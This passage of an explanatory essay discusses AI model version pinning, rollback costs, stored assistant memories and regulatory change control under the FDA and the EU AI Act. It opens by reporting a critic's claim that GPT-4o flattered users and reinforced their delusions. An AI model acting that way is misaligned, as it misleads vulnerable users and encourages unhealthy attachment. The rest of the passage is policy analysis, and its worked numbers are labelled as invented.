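The strongest reason to limit pinning is safety. If the old version sometimes recommends a dangerous dose, a pharmacy that stays on it for six months exposes its customers to that fault the whole time. VentureBeat reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o was unsafe because it tended to flatter users and reinforce delusions, and that the campaign to keep it was itself a sign of the problem. By this reasoning, the users most attached to a model may be those who most need it to change. But attachment alone does not show that a model has harmed someone, and many of GPT-4o's defenders used it for ordinary work.

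Old versions also take up computing capacity. Anthropic gives this as its reason for retiring models, while acknowledging that users have to migrate and researchers can no longer make comparisons. In September 2026, Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users to save capacity and said it would keep serving them until further notice. About six weeks later, it announced that it would redirect requests for two of the models.

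Each extra version also means the provider must split its testing further. Anthropic listed 16 active models in late 2026. If each ran on all three kinds of hardware the company uses, a change to its serving software would need checks on 48 combinations of model and hardware. Older versions may therefore get less attention. Anthropic warned in an earlier edition of its guidance that deprecated models were likely to be less reliable than active ones.

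Pinning can also turn a series of small changes into one large one. A customer that has used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o since its release will have to stop using it by January 2027, and OpenAI recommends moving to GPT-6 Luna. The customer will then get the combined effect of more than two years of updates at once. By running its tests on each new version as it comes out, the customer could at least see which release caused a problem.

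None of this justifies very short notice for ordinary updates. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer who had relied on an older preview model complained that a newer one made things up 90% of the time on the same task. This is a single complaint, but a customer with that problem needs time to find another model. Providers can make an exception for urgent faults, as OpenAI's policy does, and still give customers months to prepare for other changes.

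### Monitoring and rollback

After full release, the pharmacy can check what share of its answers include the warning, and the provider can monitor complaints and test scores. Both will miss harm that nobody measures. For example, a patient may not ask a follow-up question that a longer answer would have prompted.

If the problem is serious, the provider can roll back to the old version. This removes the fault, but it is a second abrupt change for anyone who has adapted to the new version. Users may have started asking for more detail, and the pharmacy may have rewritten its prompts to make the short answers more complete. Those prompts could make the old version's answers far too long. People who joined after the update will be using the old version for the first time.

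A quick rollback is less disruptive than a late one. In the earlier relearning example, the disruption from a change is 4 points plus the square of the gap between what the user expects and what she gets. The switch from 400 words to 100 is a gap of 10 units, so its disruption is 104 points. If her expectations then move 20% of the remaining distance each day, a later rollback creates a larger gap and disrupts her more.

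| Rollback after | How far her expectations have moved | Cost of the rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 units | 8 |
| 4 days | 5.9 units | 39 |
| 14 days | 9.6 units | 95 |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest why a rollback within days, such as OpenAI's in April 2025, may cause little disruption. After two weeks, a rollback disrupts the user almost as much as the update did, and it only returns her to where she started. If the fault is minor, it may be better to repair the new version. A provider could also phase in the old version for users who have adapted to the new one, unless the fault is dangerous.

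Restoring a model's old weights doesn't remove any memories the assistant stored while the new version was running, and the old version will read them. If the new version gave a user very short answers and recorded that she likes them because she never complained, the assistant may keep giving her short answers after the rollback.

### Approving changes in advance

Most chatbot providers decide for themselves which changes need a review, but a significant change to a medical device can require a new review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since manufacturers may want to retrain AI software regularly, Congress changed the law in 2022 to let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

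Suppose a device marks possible tumours on scans, and its manufacturer wants to retrain it every year. Under the FDA's guidance, the manufacturer's plan for these changes has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining on scans from more hospitals. The second is a protocol for carrying them out, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests the new version must pass, and how the manufacturer will release it and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. If a retrained version fails the tests, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer also can't use the plan to change the device's intended use.

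The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A provider has to assess such a system before selling it and again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Another company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

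An amendment in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Systems on the market before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives their providers a reason to prefer changes that look small.

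Under either scheme, many small changes can add up to a change that should have been reviewed. If the tumour detector finds 94% of tumours when the FDA authorises it, and each update may be up to one percentage point worse than the version before, ten permitted updates could lower that to 84%. A fixed minimum for every version, such as 92%, would block the third one-point drop.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes uses a fixed baseline of this kind for devices that follow its most common route to market. Manufacturers should compare a changed device with the version the agency last cleared, so that they account for the cumulative effect of earlier changes. The AI Act's definition refers to "a change" and does not explain how to treat a series, so a provider might argue that none of its ten updates was substantial on its own. Comparing the current system with the one originally assessed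 would prevent this, and it fits the purpose of the rule, since buyers rely on that assessment.

Neither scheme normally covers a general-purpose chatbot, but its provider could adopt the same rule voluntarily. In the pharmacy example, the provider could keep the 400-word version as a reference and order a full review whenever the current version gets wrong more than a set share of the questions the reference answers correctly, even if the latest update was small.
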